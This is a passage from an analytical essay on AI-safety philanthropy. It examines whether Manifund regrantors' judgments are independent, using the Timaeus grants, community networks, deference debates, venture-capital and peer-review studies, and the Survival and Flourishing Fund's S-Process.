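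The 80% figure is by money, though, and eleven grants of at least $500,000 account for about $23m of the $31m. If the staff would have made all eleven, the figure implies that they would have approved only about $2m of the remaining $8m. The smaller grants may therefore have been far more independent than the total suggests. The fund did not give the percentage by number of grants.

The staff were also judging their own programme after a few months, before most projects had produced anything. Regrantors' pay depended partly on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started, which gave them a reason to choose projects the staff would like. The fund planned a more systematic review from October, but the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page records that the fund shut down in November when FTX collapsed.

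### Why co-funding can't measure error correlation

Competent regrantors whose mistakes are unrelated will still fund more of the same projects than they would by choosing at random. Suppose there are 100 proposals, of which 20 are good, and two regrantors each fund 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Each makes 20 grants, so if they chose at random, they would have about four projects in common. If their mistakes are independent, they will share about eight, seven of them good. The extra overlap comes from both regrantors favouring good proposals, not from shared error.

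Working out ρ would require at least two regrantors' separate opinions of the same proposals, including those they rejected, and a later measure of each proposal's value. Manifund's index records only approvals, so a proposal that thirteen regrantors all rejected for the same bad reason would look the same as one that none of them had opened.

The index also omits some projects that regrantors favor. Manifund publishes every grant, so it advises regrantors to send anything unsuitable for publication to another funder. The index therefore probably underrepresents sensitive projects and those that a regrantor would be embarrassed to defend in public. If public exposure pushes regrantors towards safe choices, the record would show more agreement than their private opinions would.

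The public evidence on outcomes is mostly a list of successes. Manifund asked an AI system, Claude Cowork, to rank its past regrants in hindsight, and included the first five and the eighth in its selection of top hits. Some hits had several backers. Four regrantors funded Timaeus, three funded Apollo Research, and two funded the newsletter ChinaTalk, which now has five full-time staff. Other hits had only one backer. Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, an AI consciousness researcher who was about to look for a job and later founded Eleos AI. Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a project that became a standard test of hazardous knowledge in AI models.

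The list of successes includes both shared and solo grants, but it leaves out the regrants that failed. Testing whether a second backer improves the odds of success would require following up all the early grants of both kinds and judging their results by something other than later fundraising.

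## What regrantors, applicants and surveys say about shared views

Manifund's index records who paid for a project, but not why. Regrantors often explain their reasons in comments on the site, and many name the people whose advice they took. The comments on Timaeus, the programme's favourite success, let readers trace how a good opinion of it passed from one person to the next.

### How support for Timaeus spread

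In 2023, Jesse Hoogland's team posted a proposal on Manifund to spend six months testing developmental interpretability. The team believed that neural networks acquire much of their internal structure through phase transitions, which are sudden changes during training, and that studying these changes could reveal what a network has learned. It had no other funding yet, but had sent similar requests to two other funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed.

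Manifund has given two accounts of what happened next. In the later one, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd followed Evan Hubinger's lead. But *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, a Manifund newsletter from the time, reports that Weinberg was excited about the project and offered to match 10% of other regrantors' money, and that Hubinger accepted her offer. If the newsletter is right, Weinberg liked the project before Hubinger funded it, and the later account overstates how much she followed him.

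Kidd then gave $20,000. He co-directs MATS, where Hubinger had mentored Hoogland. Some of the reasons in Kidd's comment are first-hand. Hoogland's research at MATS had impressed him, and so had a recent meeting with Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who first proposed the idea. Kidd also cites Hubinger's endorsement and regrant, and support from Murfet and from David Krueger, an academic AI researcher. He had read several posts about the research and watched talks, but felt he still didn't "entirely grasp the research direction".

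The proposal lists Murfet as a core team member, so his support was hardly an outside opinion. Kidd added a second first-hand view of Hoogland, but he relied heavily on others to judge whether the research would work. That may have been reasonable for $20,000, which he estimated would pay for half a paper, especially since the team had told him it needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant.

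Abramovitch, the fourth regrantor, gave $10,000. When Manifund later questioned a $200,000 grant from a single regrantor to the research group Epoch AI, it said it would have preferred several regrantors to contribute, "as with Timaeus", because that would be further evidence from multiple experts. The four regrantors' support for Timaeus is better evidence about Hoogland, whom at least two of them had seen at work, than about developmental interpretability.

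According to Manifund, many regrantors were "independently excited" about Apollo Research before three of them coordinated a grant. Two of the three, Hubinger and Tristan Hume, worked at Anthropic, according to Manifund's list of regrantors. Hume's reasons included the founders' contribution to Anthropic's research. The two could have formed their opinions separately and still relied on much of the same evidence.

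### Whether later funding proves the early bet right

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) gives the calculation behind the claim that the early Timaeus grants would now be worth $7.6m as an investment. The first regrants were followed by $455,000 from SFF in late 2023, two grants of $2m and $1.5m from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and the $160m for Resolution. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160m, or $32m. That is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023, so Manifund multiplies the regrantors' contribution by 53.

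The 20% is a guess. Manifund considers it conservative, since roughly half of Resolution's founding team seems to have come from Timaeus, but Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52m of the $160m depends on hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. Counting only the other $108m reduces the regrantors' hypothetical stake to about $5.16m, just below the $5.2m regranting budget it was supposed to repay. The calculation also leaves out dilution, the loss of ownership that early investors suffer when a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of the three following years, the stake would be worth about $3.9m even with the full $160m.

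These numbers measure how much money later funders were willing to give, not whether the research makes AI safer, and those funders may have been following the regrantors. Hoogland told Manifund that public support let other funders see who backed the work and why, and that he was "pretty sure" it played a significant role in winning money from SFF and others.

This weakens Manifund's case, because the more the early regrants caused the later funding, the weaker that funding is as evidence that the regrants were good choices. Suppose a project has an even chance of being good, and a later funder who judges it independently approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Approval then raises the chance that the project is good to 70%. If the funder follows the early backers half the time and judges independently otherwise, approval raises it only to 57%. Manifund thinks Timaeus would probably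 have raised the later money anyway. That would make the later grants better evidence, but it would also mean the regrants achieved less.

Even a funder who had never heard of the regrants could share the regrantors' mistakes. If everyone in the field overrates the importance of understanding how networks learn, Coefficient Giving's staff could read the proposal carefully and still make the same error as Hubinger. A bigger grant doesn't solve this, because even $160m from one institution reflects only that institution's judgment.

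Research results are a better test because people outside the funding network can also judge them. In a post, Manifund cites many papers, a conference in November 2023 and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. It concludes that the work has confirmed the importance of phase transitions and shown that the agenda is worth pursuing. But the post's author calls his understanding of the field shallow and says he is not well placed to judge the agenda's chances.

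Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports more mixed results from a later Manifund grant. The team had asked for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680. It did not attempt all four, partly for lack of money and partly because its priorities changed. One project led to a position paper and then to a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, where most reviewers work outside AI safety. The team never built its proposed detector for backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input), but someone else independently completed a similar project with good results.

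When other researchers spend their own time on an idea, it has probably persuaded more people than just the friends of the person who proposed it. Independent discovery also suggests that the idea was sound, but it makes the grant look less essential, since somebody else was going to do the work.

Some of the outside support is closer to the network than it seems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded one of the papers, and Manifund believes that about half of Resolution's founding team came from the institute. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers now work in this area, so Timaeus isn't alone in taking it seriously. Two Manifund regrantors, Kidd and Neel Nanda, helped fund the 2024 edition of the *Shallow Review*.

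### Where shared opinions come from

MATS, which connects Hoogland, Hubinger and Kidd, had 1,220 applicants for its summer 2024 programme, and Kidd expected to accept 3–5% of them. He writes that MATS chooses scholars to fit "established mentors' preferences" rather than for their original research ideas. A newcomer therefore typically spends ten weeks on a question an established researcher already considers worthwhile.

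MATS mentors want different kinds of research. Kidd estimates that about half of the program's technical research is basic and half is applied, and 78 people applied to be mentors for the following winter. But a team of advisers chose mentors from those applicants, and the mentors then chose the scholars, so a research direction that no senior person likes has little chance of getting into the program.

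People who come through such programmes may later choose what to fund. Hoogland is on Manifund's 2026 list, and Resolution's grant includes a small budget for supporting other organisations' research. A researcher can go through a mentor's programme, receive a grant from that mentor, and later make grants himself. He is unlikely to have started with a completely different view of the field from his mentor's, though he may have since learned that his mentor was wrong about many things.

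Introductory courses bring people without mentors into AI safety. BlueDot Impact runs such courses, and the Center for AI Safety promotes a textbook by its director, Dan Hendrycks. Kidd praised both organisations but saw no reason why they should be "the only players in this space", so he funded a competing textbook. In the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Austin Chen of Manifund groups BlueDot with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the forecast AI 2027 as projects that spread ideas from "people in our community" more widely. A course like BlueDot's can bring in thousands of people who all start with much the same reading.

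Offices have a similar effect. Besides running MATS, Kidd sat on the board of a London office for AI safety researchers and often worked from FAR Labs in Berkeley. The head of FAR AI, which runs FAR Labs, was also a Manifund regrantor. Manifund lists Alexandra Bates as a programme manager at Constellation, another shared office in Berkeley. Kidd has asked for proposals to open community spaces elsewhere, such as in Japan, France and Bangalore. People there would work around a different group of colleagues, although they might have taken the same courses.

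### Recommendations and deference

Many grants begin with a recommendation from a mutual contact. Hubinger wrote on Manifund that "someone I trust" had specifically recommended one independent researcher's project. Abramovitch didn't know the researchers studying how the public reacts to effective-altruist ideas, but he backed their study because people he trusted recommended them. He also says on his profile that he will fund a capable, "value-aligned" person in his network even when he can't adequately assess the research.

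Regrantors also defer to the people they fund. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo says that his respect for Oliver Habryka's thinking and judgment largely motivated one of his grants. Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which helps academics from other fields work on AI safety, after writing that he didn't know how to evaluate its more speculative research and would "rather defer to experts", by which he meant people at PIBBSS. He had some evidence of his own, since he knew some of the staff and could name earlier research that had impressed him, but he relied mainly on PIBBSS to judge whether its research was promising.

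People have disagreed for years about whether shared views are a problem. *Doing EA Better* (2023), by a group of anonymous effective altruists, argues that the community defers too much to a few senior people and mistakes shared values for good judgment. It also argues that a group needs members with different backgrounds who can challenge its leaders if it wants to solve difficult problems, and that concentrated funding discourages such challenges.

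Gregory Lewis defends deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that if somebody is as well informed and careful as you are, you have no reason to give your own opinion more weight than theirs. So if most such people disagree with you, he thinks you should change your mind, even if you can't see what is wrong with your argument. In *Deferring* (2022), Owen Cotton-Barratt also accepts that people often have to rely on others, since nobody has time to investigate everything, but he worries that people will lose track of which opinions they have worked out for themselves.

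The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lewis's argument is strongest when the other people reached their views separately, and his rule gives the wrong answer if you count ten people who all relied on one colleague as ten witnesses. To address this, Lewis recommends stating two opinions, one based on your own reasoning and one that also takes other people's views into account. Kidd came close to doing this for Timaeus. He didn't put a number on his own view of the research, but readers could see that the endorsements had made up for what he didn't understand.

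Deference does more harm in regranting than it does for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. A regrantor who defers to Hubinger may choose better projects than she would alone, but Hubinger already has a budget, which donors could increase if they wanted his opinion. They gain more from a slightly less accurate regrantor who knows about projects he would miss.

### What surveys can add

Surveys of the wider community can show which assumptions are common, though none of those below sampled regrantors. Rethink Priorities' 2020 survey of effective altruists found that people more involved in the movement gave higher priority to risks from AI. Whether involvement changes people's minds or people who already worry about AI become more involved, a donor recruiting from the most active members would get a more uniform group.

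AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers in 2024. Few of the researchers thought the field was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrives. Respondents also misjudged what others in their community believed, so a regrantor who gives up an unusual opinion to fit the apparent consensus may be deferring to a view that most of the community doesn't hold.

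Researchers find the clearest divisions when they compare the community with outsiders. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The two groups' views barely moved closer despite months of discussion and rewards for persuasive arguments.

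A smaller project by the same institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics because they disagreed, and had them spend eight weeks examining each other's reasons. The worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Regrantors recruited only from the first group could have lively arguments over whether the risk was 10% or 40% without hearing from anyone who put it at 0.1%.

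These gaps can't show which group is wrong, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had been far too doubtful, though the AI experts, who had closer ties to effective altruism, were somewhat less so. When the institute reviewed the forecasts in 2025, it found no relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk. The results therefore don't show whose view of that risk to trust, but they do illustrate that a community's shared opinion can be right as well as wrong, and that outsiders can share mistakes too.

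### Disagreement inside the network

People who share a fear of AI can still disagree about which work to fund. Kidd funded PIBBSS partly because he thought large funders had moved away from its kind of research and towards applied work. He preferred the strategy of his own programme, MATS, but thought the field also needed a home for "weird ideas". He urged PIBBSS not to become more conventional to raise money. *What's the deal with evals*, a forum post, makes a related complaint that funders seem "enchanted" with evals, or tests of what AI models can do. Both are individual impressions, and the post invites correction. But if funders do share such a preference, Kidd's grant went against it.

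Regrantors also criticise projects that their friends support. Abramovitch refused to fund a TikTok channel about AI safety although people he respected had given it money. He thought that about $100,000 a year was too much to pay somebody to post short clips, and that cheaper staff could achieve four or five times as much for the same money. He posted these objections on the project's page, where the creator and the other donors could reply. In the cascade model, someone in his position might have taken the earlier donations as a reason to give.

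Regrantors and Manifund can also disagree about a grant after it has been paid. Nanda was less enthusiastic about the *Shallow Review* grant than Manifund was, even though he had helped to fund it. When Manifund suggested that the policy group SaferAI might be growing too fast, Adam Gleave, who had given it $100,000, continued to defend the grant. When Manifund criticised Hendrycks for funding a publication run by his own organisation, he objected that it was too early to judge the result.

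These disputes are mostly about cost, management and timing. They are good evidence that regrantors don't simply copy one another, but they rarely concern the beliefs that nearly everybody in the programme shares, such as the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that small research groups can help to prevent it. Two regrantors can disagree about a salary without either asking whether the project would matter if AI developed more slowly than they expect.

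Regrantors' written reasons also can't establish how independent their judgments are. Some regrantors write their explanations long after deciding. Abramovitch did this for a grant to a young researcher, beginning his explanation with "About time I wrote up my reasoning". By then, a regrantor may remember the argument that persuaded them more clearly than the conversation that first interested them. Regrantors can report that a friend recommended a project, but they are much less likely to notice an assumption they picked up years earlier from a course or a mentor, especially if everyone they work with shares it.

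## Evidence from venture capital and scientific peer review

Like regrantors, venture capitalists and scientific reviewers judge uncertain projects, often led by people they know. In both fields, researchers can compare decisions with results instead of relying on people's accounts of their reasons. Startups eventually go public, get acquired or fail, and scientists often publish the work they proposed even if a funder turned it down.

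### Investors with similar backgrounds

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, often in groups called syndicates. *The cost of friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016) found that investors who share an ethnic, educational or career background are more likely to form a syndicate, and that their joint investments are less likely to succeed, especially in early-stage companies.

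There are two obvious explanations. Friends may accept a weaker company because they enjoy working together or trust each other's enthusiasm, or they may choose equally good companies and manage them worse, for example because neither wants to tell the other that the founder should be replaced. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, since either problem can make a company fail. After several tests, Gompers and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause is poor decisions made after the investment.

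If so, the study provides little evidence that similar people choose worse projects, which is the main worry about regrantors. Venture capitalists often sit on boards, help hire managers and decide whether a company gets more money. Most regrantors are much less involved in a project after making the grant. The finding is more relevant when two regrantors with the same training advise a new organisation.

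Gompers and colleagues also compared similar investors with dissimilar ones in the same industry. In a field where nearly everyone has the same background, there would be few dissimilar pairs to compare, so similarity could do a lot of harm without it showing up in the data.

### Investors with many connections

Being well connected, however, seems to help investors. *Who You Know Matters* (Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu, 2004) uses US data from 1980 to 2003 to map which venture capital firms invested together. The simplest measure of a firm's position is its number of partners. Another gives more weight to partners who are themselves well connected, and a third measures how often a firm lies on the shortest path between two others.

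Hochberg and colleagues measured each venture capital firm's connections over five years and then followed its new fund for about ten. On average, 34.2% of a fund's companies went public or were acquired. The figure was about two percentage points higher for firms whose connections were one standard deviation above average. Among Californian firms, the difference was about five points, against an average of 35.7%. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for experience and past performance. The published version, *Whom You Know Matters* (2007), also reports that better-networked firms did better.

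Companies with a well-connected lead investor were also more likely to reach another funding round. After the first round, 72.4% did so, compared with 66.8% on average. This is weaker evidence of good judgment, because the next round may come from the lead investor's own contacts. Manifund's use of later grants to show that Timaeus was a good choice has the same problem. Public offerings and sales are a better test, because stock-market investors and corporate buyers are less likely to belong to the original investors' circle.

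The two findings are compatible because a firm can have many connections to partners from other industries and cities, who may have little in common with it. Hochberg and colleagues suggest that such partners pass on information about distant markets and give a second opinion on a deal. A regrantor who knows people in many fields could benefit in the same way, but one who knows a hundred people in Berkeley has many connections with little variety among them.

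A well-connected investor's success may also come at other investors' expense. If she hears about a promising company first, she makes money that someone else would have made. A donor gains little when one regrantor finds a project before another does, except that the grantee may get the money sooner.

An investor's record can also reflect who comes to her for money. *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (2007) finds that companies with more experienced investors are more likely to go public, partly because the investors help them and partly because better companies end up with experienced investors. The second effect is almost twice as important. If strong applicants approach the best-known regrantors, those regrantors will have impressive records even if their judgment is ordinary.

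### Reviewers who work in the applicant's area

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, relies on committees of working scientists to score applications. These scientists know their own areas best and may also want those areas to receive more money. The economist Danielle Li quotes one reviewer's view that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

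Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. This measures shared research interests rather than friendship.

Better scientists also get cited more, so Li compared applicants whom the same number of committee members had cited, but who differed in how many of those members were "permanent". Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones. An appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* supports this comparison by showing that, among applicants whom two members had cited, quality was similar whether those members were permanent, temporary or one of each.

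Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often apply for these grants with nearly finished research and publish it even without the money, so she matched applications to later papers and counted their citations. Manifund's grant index omits rejected projects, so researchers can't use it to do the same.

Expertise should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, while bias should help both. Li found both effects. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. Committees were also better at recognising good research by these applicants. The correlation Li used to measure this was over 50% higher when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area.

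Li estimated that if committees treated applicants close to influential members like everyone else, the quality of the research they funded would fall by 2–3%, so on balance the benefits of expertise outweighed the harm from bias. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), describes the benefits as only "weakly" greater.

#### How much bias expertise can outweigh

A simplified model, separate from Li's, shows why a well-informed reviewer can be fairly biased and still be useful. A project's value is what it achieves beyond the best other use of the money, so projects above zero deserve funding. Values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer's estimate has a correlation of r with the true value, and she approves a project if she expects its value to exceed −B, where B is her bias. The average gain per application is then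 approximately

gain = 0.4 × r × exp(−B² / 2r²)

An impartial outsider with r = 0.4 achieves a gain of 0.16. An insider with r = 0.6 achieves 0.24 if she has no bias, and 0.22 if her bias is 0.25. Her gain falls to the outsider's level only when her bias reaches 0.54, at which point she approves about 82% of applications instead of half. A small bias reduces the gain only slightly because it changes only the decisions on borderline projects, which are worth almost as much as the alternatives. Better information also helps her avoid very bad projects and recognise very good ones.

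But this compares one insider with one outsider, and Li's 3.1% is also the effect of just one more close member on a committee of roughly 25 to 50 people. If everyone in a group is an insider, they may all favour the same area, and averaging their judgments would not remove that shared bias.

Li's measure of quality can also miss a mistake that a whole field makes. If neuroscientists overrate a technique, reviewers will favour applications that use it, and other neuroscientists will cite the resulting papers. The reviewers would then appear to have good judgment.

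Favouritism may also affect people who never apply. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worries that students from minorities or rural institutions may see a "clubby" field and decide not to enter it. Her estimate of research quality covers only applications that the committees received. Data on regrantors would also miss anyone who doesn't contact them because the regrantors all seem to know one another.

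### Schools of thought

Reviewers can favour people close to them even without an obvious personal reason. *The sociology of scientific validity* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) analysed 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, not whether it is important or exciting. The study measured how many co-authorship links separated authors from reviewers.

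Reviewers' scores were about 0.11 points more favourable, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were to the authors in the network. Nepotism could explain why people favour their co-authors, but it is less likely to explain why distant reviewers gave better scores than very distant ones, because neither group had much to gain from the authors' success. Teplitskiy and colleagues think that schools of thought play a central part, because scientists who are close in the network tend to agree about what makes research sound.

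The difference doesn't show which reviewers were right. Reviewers close to the authors may have been too lenient, or more distant reviewers may have been too harsh on methods they didn't like. Li's results suggest a third possibility, that close reviewers understood the work better. But better understanding alone should have made them harsher on weak papers as well as kinder to strong ones.

This resembles the worry about regrantors more closely than ordinary nepotism does. When Lauren Mangla disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone, readers could allow for her personal interest. But nobody discloses having learned from the same essays as the applicant, and a rule against funding friends would not remove that influence. Such preferences can also influence regrantors more than reviewers at PLOS ONE, because regrantors have to predict which research will matter as well as judge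 whether it is sound.

### Why reviewers can disagree and still share an error

Reviewers often give the same application different scores, which suggests that their opinions are not very similar. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian research funders and used 89,284 of the reviews in their main analysis. They calculated reliability, the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from differences between reviews of the same application. Reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review, and between 0.50 and 0.65 for the average of the three to five reviews that an application typically received.

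Most of the disagreement depended on the application or on how an individual reviewer responded to it. Very little came from some reviewers being consistently stricter or less predictable than others. Expert reviewers disagreed roughly 15% more than panel members, perhaps because they noticed more points on which informed people differ. Reviewers of the same gender or similar age agreed only slightly more than others. Hesselberg and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers shared friends or research assumptions, so their results don't show how much agreement a common network would produce.

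Reviewers can give similar scores even when reliability is low. The Norwegian foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores and also the lowest reliability, because nearly all its applications scored about the same. *Why do reviewers disagree?* therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports very high agreement on applications for EU research grants. The Marie Curie paper suggests this agreement may partly reflect the applications' generally high quality.

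Even reliable scores can be wrong. Suppose all reviewers overrate applications from famous laboratories. Each score then combines the project's real quality, this shared error and the reviewer's individual error, as in the earlier formula. If these make up 15%, 10% and 75% of the variation in scores, the reliability of one review is 0.25, about the same as at the Norwegian funders.

| Reviews averaged | Reliability | Variation in the average score that reflects real quality |
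|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 34% |
| 14 | 0.82 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 58% |

With 100 reviews, a second group of 100 reviewers would give almost the same average scores. But 40% of the variation left after individual errors cancel comes from the laboratories' fame, so quality can never explain more than 60% of it. A funder who checked only whether reviewers agreed would wrongly conclude that the process had become excellent.

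In this example, low agreement at least limits the error correlation ρ. A laboratory's fame is unrelated to the project's quality, so ρ can't be higher than the reliability of a single review. The correlation is about 0.12, and could not exceed 0.25 even if reviewers noticed nothing about the projects' quality.

That limit disappears if reviewers all ignore something important. Suppose they notice a project's technical quality but not the value of its novelty, and the two are unrelated. They then all underrate unusually novel projects, but this shared error doesn't make their scores agree, because novelty doesn't affect the scores. Technical quality could account for 25% of the variation in scores and individual error for 75%, giving a reliability of 0.25 as before. If the value of novelty varies between projects as much as the individual errors do, the correlation between reviewers' total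 errors, ρ, is 0.5, even though their scores barely agree.

A good project that every reviewer rejects is also hard to notice, because reviewers agree more readily on rejections, so it would look like a clearly weak one. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Expertise made no difference. Some of this gap may be due to chance, since two reviewers who both reject most applications will often reject the same ones.

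### How criticism spreads

Reviewers also respond more strongly to criticism than to praise. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and could change their scores after seeing other evaluators' scores. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. It made no measurable difference whether the other scores came from people in similar or different fields.

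*How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review* (Smith, Kennard and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among journal editors. When reviewers with different viewpoints make a paper's value less certain, editors tend to side with the most negative reviewer. Choosing varied reviewers can therefore make decisions more cautious if the decision-maker treats any objection as a reason to refuse.

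Regrantors don't need their most negative colleague's approval, but they can read one another's public comments. If they react as the evaluators did, an objection like Marcus Abramovitch's to the TikTok channel will discourage other regrantors more than an equally strong endorsement would encourage them. This could stop a wasteful grant, but if the objection is mistaken, several regrantors may repeat the mistake.

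### How far the findings apply to regranting

The four settings differ in how much is at stake, what people learn from their decisions and who makes them.

| Setting | Stakes | Feedback | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | The investors' own returns | Public offering, sale or failure within about ten years | One firm or a syndicate |
| NIH committees | An average of $1.7m for each of the main research grants | Publications and citations | Funding mostly follows the committee's average score |
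| PLOS ONE | Publication of a paper | Later research may confirm or contradict the paper | An editor, with reviewers' advice |
| Manifund regranting | An average of about $13,600 per grant in the 2025 cycle | Grantees' reports, research results and later funding | One regrantor |

Venture capitalists' tendency to favour similar people probably carries over to regrantors. Venture capitalists choose partners like themselves even though doing so can lose them money and they eventually find out which companies failed. Regrantors risk other people's money and get much less feedback, so they have less chance of learning to correct such a preference. The size of the drop in success caused by similarity does not carry over, because it seems to depend on how investors manage companies after investing.

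Li's finding that insiders are both better informed and more biased probably applies to regrantors too, but the balance between knowledge and bias could be quite different. An NIH reviewer who overrates an application has to persuade colleagues or accept that her score is one of many. A regrantor can act on her opinion immediately, so her special knowledge and her bias both have more influence. Favourable bias also matters more than unfavourable bias, since one approval is enough to fund a project.

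Larger grants merit more checking. An NIH grant of $1.7m can justify a long meeting of specialists, but such a meeting might cost more than a typical regrant. Regrantors therefore have good reason to rely on what they already know about people.

Individual regrantors' judgments are probably at least as noisy as those of the Norwegian reviewers, who had written criteria and similar applications to compare. This noise partly helps applicants, because someone whom one regrantor turns down for an idiosyncratic reason has a fair chance with the next, who will probably see the project differently. But if a project depends on something that the whole network overlooks, all thirteen regrantors could refuse it and each give a different reason.

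## How funding processes combine or separate judgments

When several people judge the same applications, the rule for turning their opinions into grants determines how much their differences matter. Averaging their scores gives a low rating to a project that one evaluator loves and the other eleven see no value in. Under regranting, the one supporter would fund that project, without having to hear any objections first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method between the two, the S-Process (short for "simulation process"), in which evaluators argue with one another and then each direct part of the money.

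### The S-Process step by step

For each application, an evaluator draws a curve showing how valuable an extra dollar would be once the project has received a given amount. The curve usually falls, because a project's first $50,000 tends to achieve more than its tenth $50,000. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing the value of letting each one direct another dollar. Everyone can revise their curves during the round. Software then divides the money by having evaluators take turns giving to whichever remaining use they value most.

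Suppose a funder has $200,000 to distribute in four $50,000 blocks through two evaluators, Ana and Ben. The funder values letting Ana direct a first, second and third block at 10, 7 and 4, and letting Ben do so at 8, 6 and 3. The four highest values are 10, 8, 7 and 6, so each evaluator directs two blocks. The table shows how Ana and Ben value the first and second block given to each of three projects.

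| Project | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, then 6 | 7, then 5 | 8.5, then 5.5 |
| Course | 8, then 7 | 4, then 2 | 6, then 4.5 |
| Unusual theory project | 0, then 0 | 8, then 6 | 4, then 3 |

Ana gives her first block to the laboratory. Ben values another block there at only 5, so he gives his first to the theory project. Ana then gives her second block to the course, and Ben gives his second to the theory project, because these are their best remaining uses. The laboratory and the course receive $50,000 each, and the theory project receives $100,000.

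If the funder followed the average instead, the laboratory and the course would get $100,000 each and the theory project nothing. The two methods give different results here only because Ben disagrees with Ana. If he had drawn the same curves as Ana, the S-Process would also have given $100,000 each to the laboratory and the course. Separate budgets keep an unusual opinion from being averaged away, but only if somebody on the panel holds it.

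The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and accepts that its grants do not represent the group's average opinion. In 2025 it recommended $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio, although at least two evaluators publicly disowned the recommendation. Still, an evaluator has less freedom than a regrantor. If Ana convinces the funder that the theory project is harmful, the funder can cut Ben's budget before any money is paid out.

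Evaluators can gain by understating how much they value a project. If Ana claimed to value the laboratory at only 3, Ben would pay for it and she could spend both her blocks on the course. Mowshowitz (2026), who has been an SFF evaluator in four rounds, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the process somewhat, but not without it being obvious. Even a little gaming would make the curves a less reliable record of opinion, because evaluators who leave popular projects to others look more independent than they are.

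### What the average of the evaluators funded

SFF also includes a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of the other evaluators' curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. It accounted for $3.58m of the $34.33m that SFF recommended in 2025. According to Manifund, it accounted for $10.40m of $63.13m in 2026, so its share rose from about 10% to 16%.

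In 2025, the Synthetic Mean's choices differed from those of the real evaluators, who worked in three panels called tracks. Of the 88 recommended grants, 55 had support from more than one track, and the Synthetic Mean added money to 28 of these. It added money to only three of the 33 grants that a single track supported. As in the example with Ana and Ben, the average added nothing to most projects with narrow support.

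The Centre for the Governance of AI received nothing from the Main Track, $7,000 from the Freedom Track and $318,000 from the Fairness Track, but $431,000 from the Synthetic Mean. This can happen when many evaluators like a project moderately and few rank it above their own favourites.

Averaging also changed who had influence. Three of the twelve evaluators were from the Fairness Track, so they had a quarter of the influence on the average. But Jaan Tallinn, the only funder that year, let them direct just $1.8m of the $30.8m that went through real evaluators, about 6%. Projects the Fairness Track evaluators supported received 63% of the Synthetic Mean's money. The S-Process therefore protects unusual opinions mainly when the funder trusts the people who hold them, while an equal-weighted average gives more influence to people he trusts less.

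The better method depends on why an evaluator is enthusiastic. If the enthusiasm usually comes from random error, averaging should lead to better project choices. If it comes from knowledge that the others lack, averaging loses some of that knowledge.

### Three panels, one pool of applications

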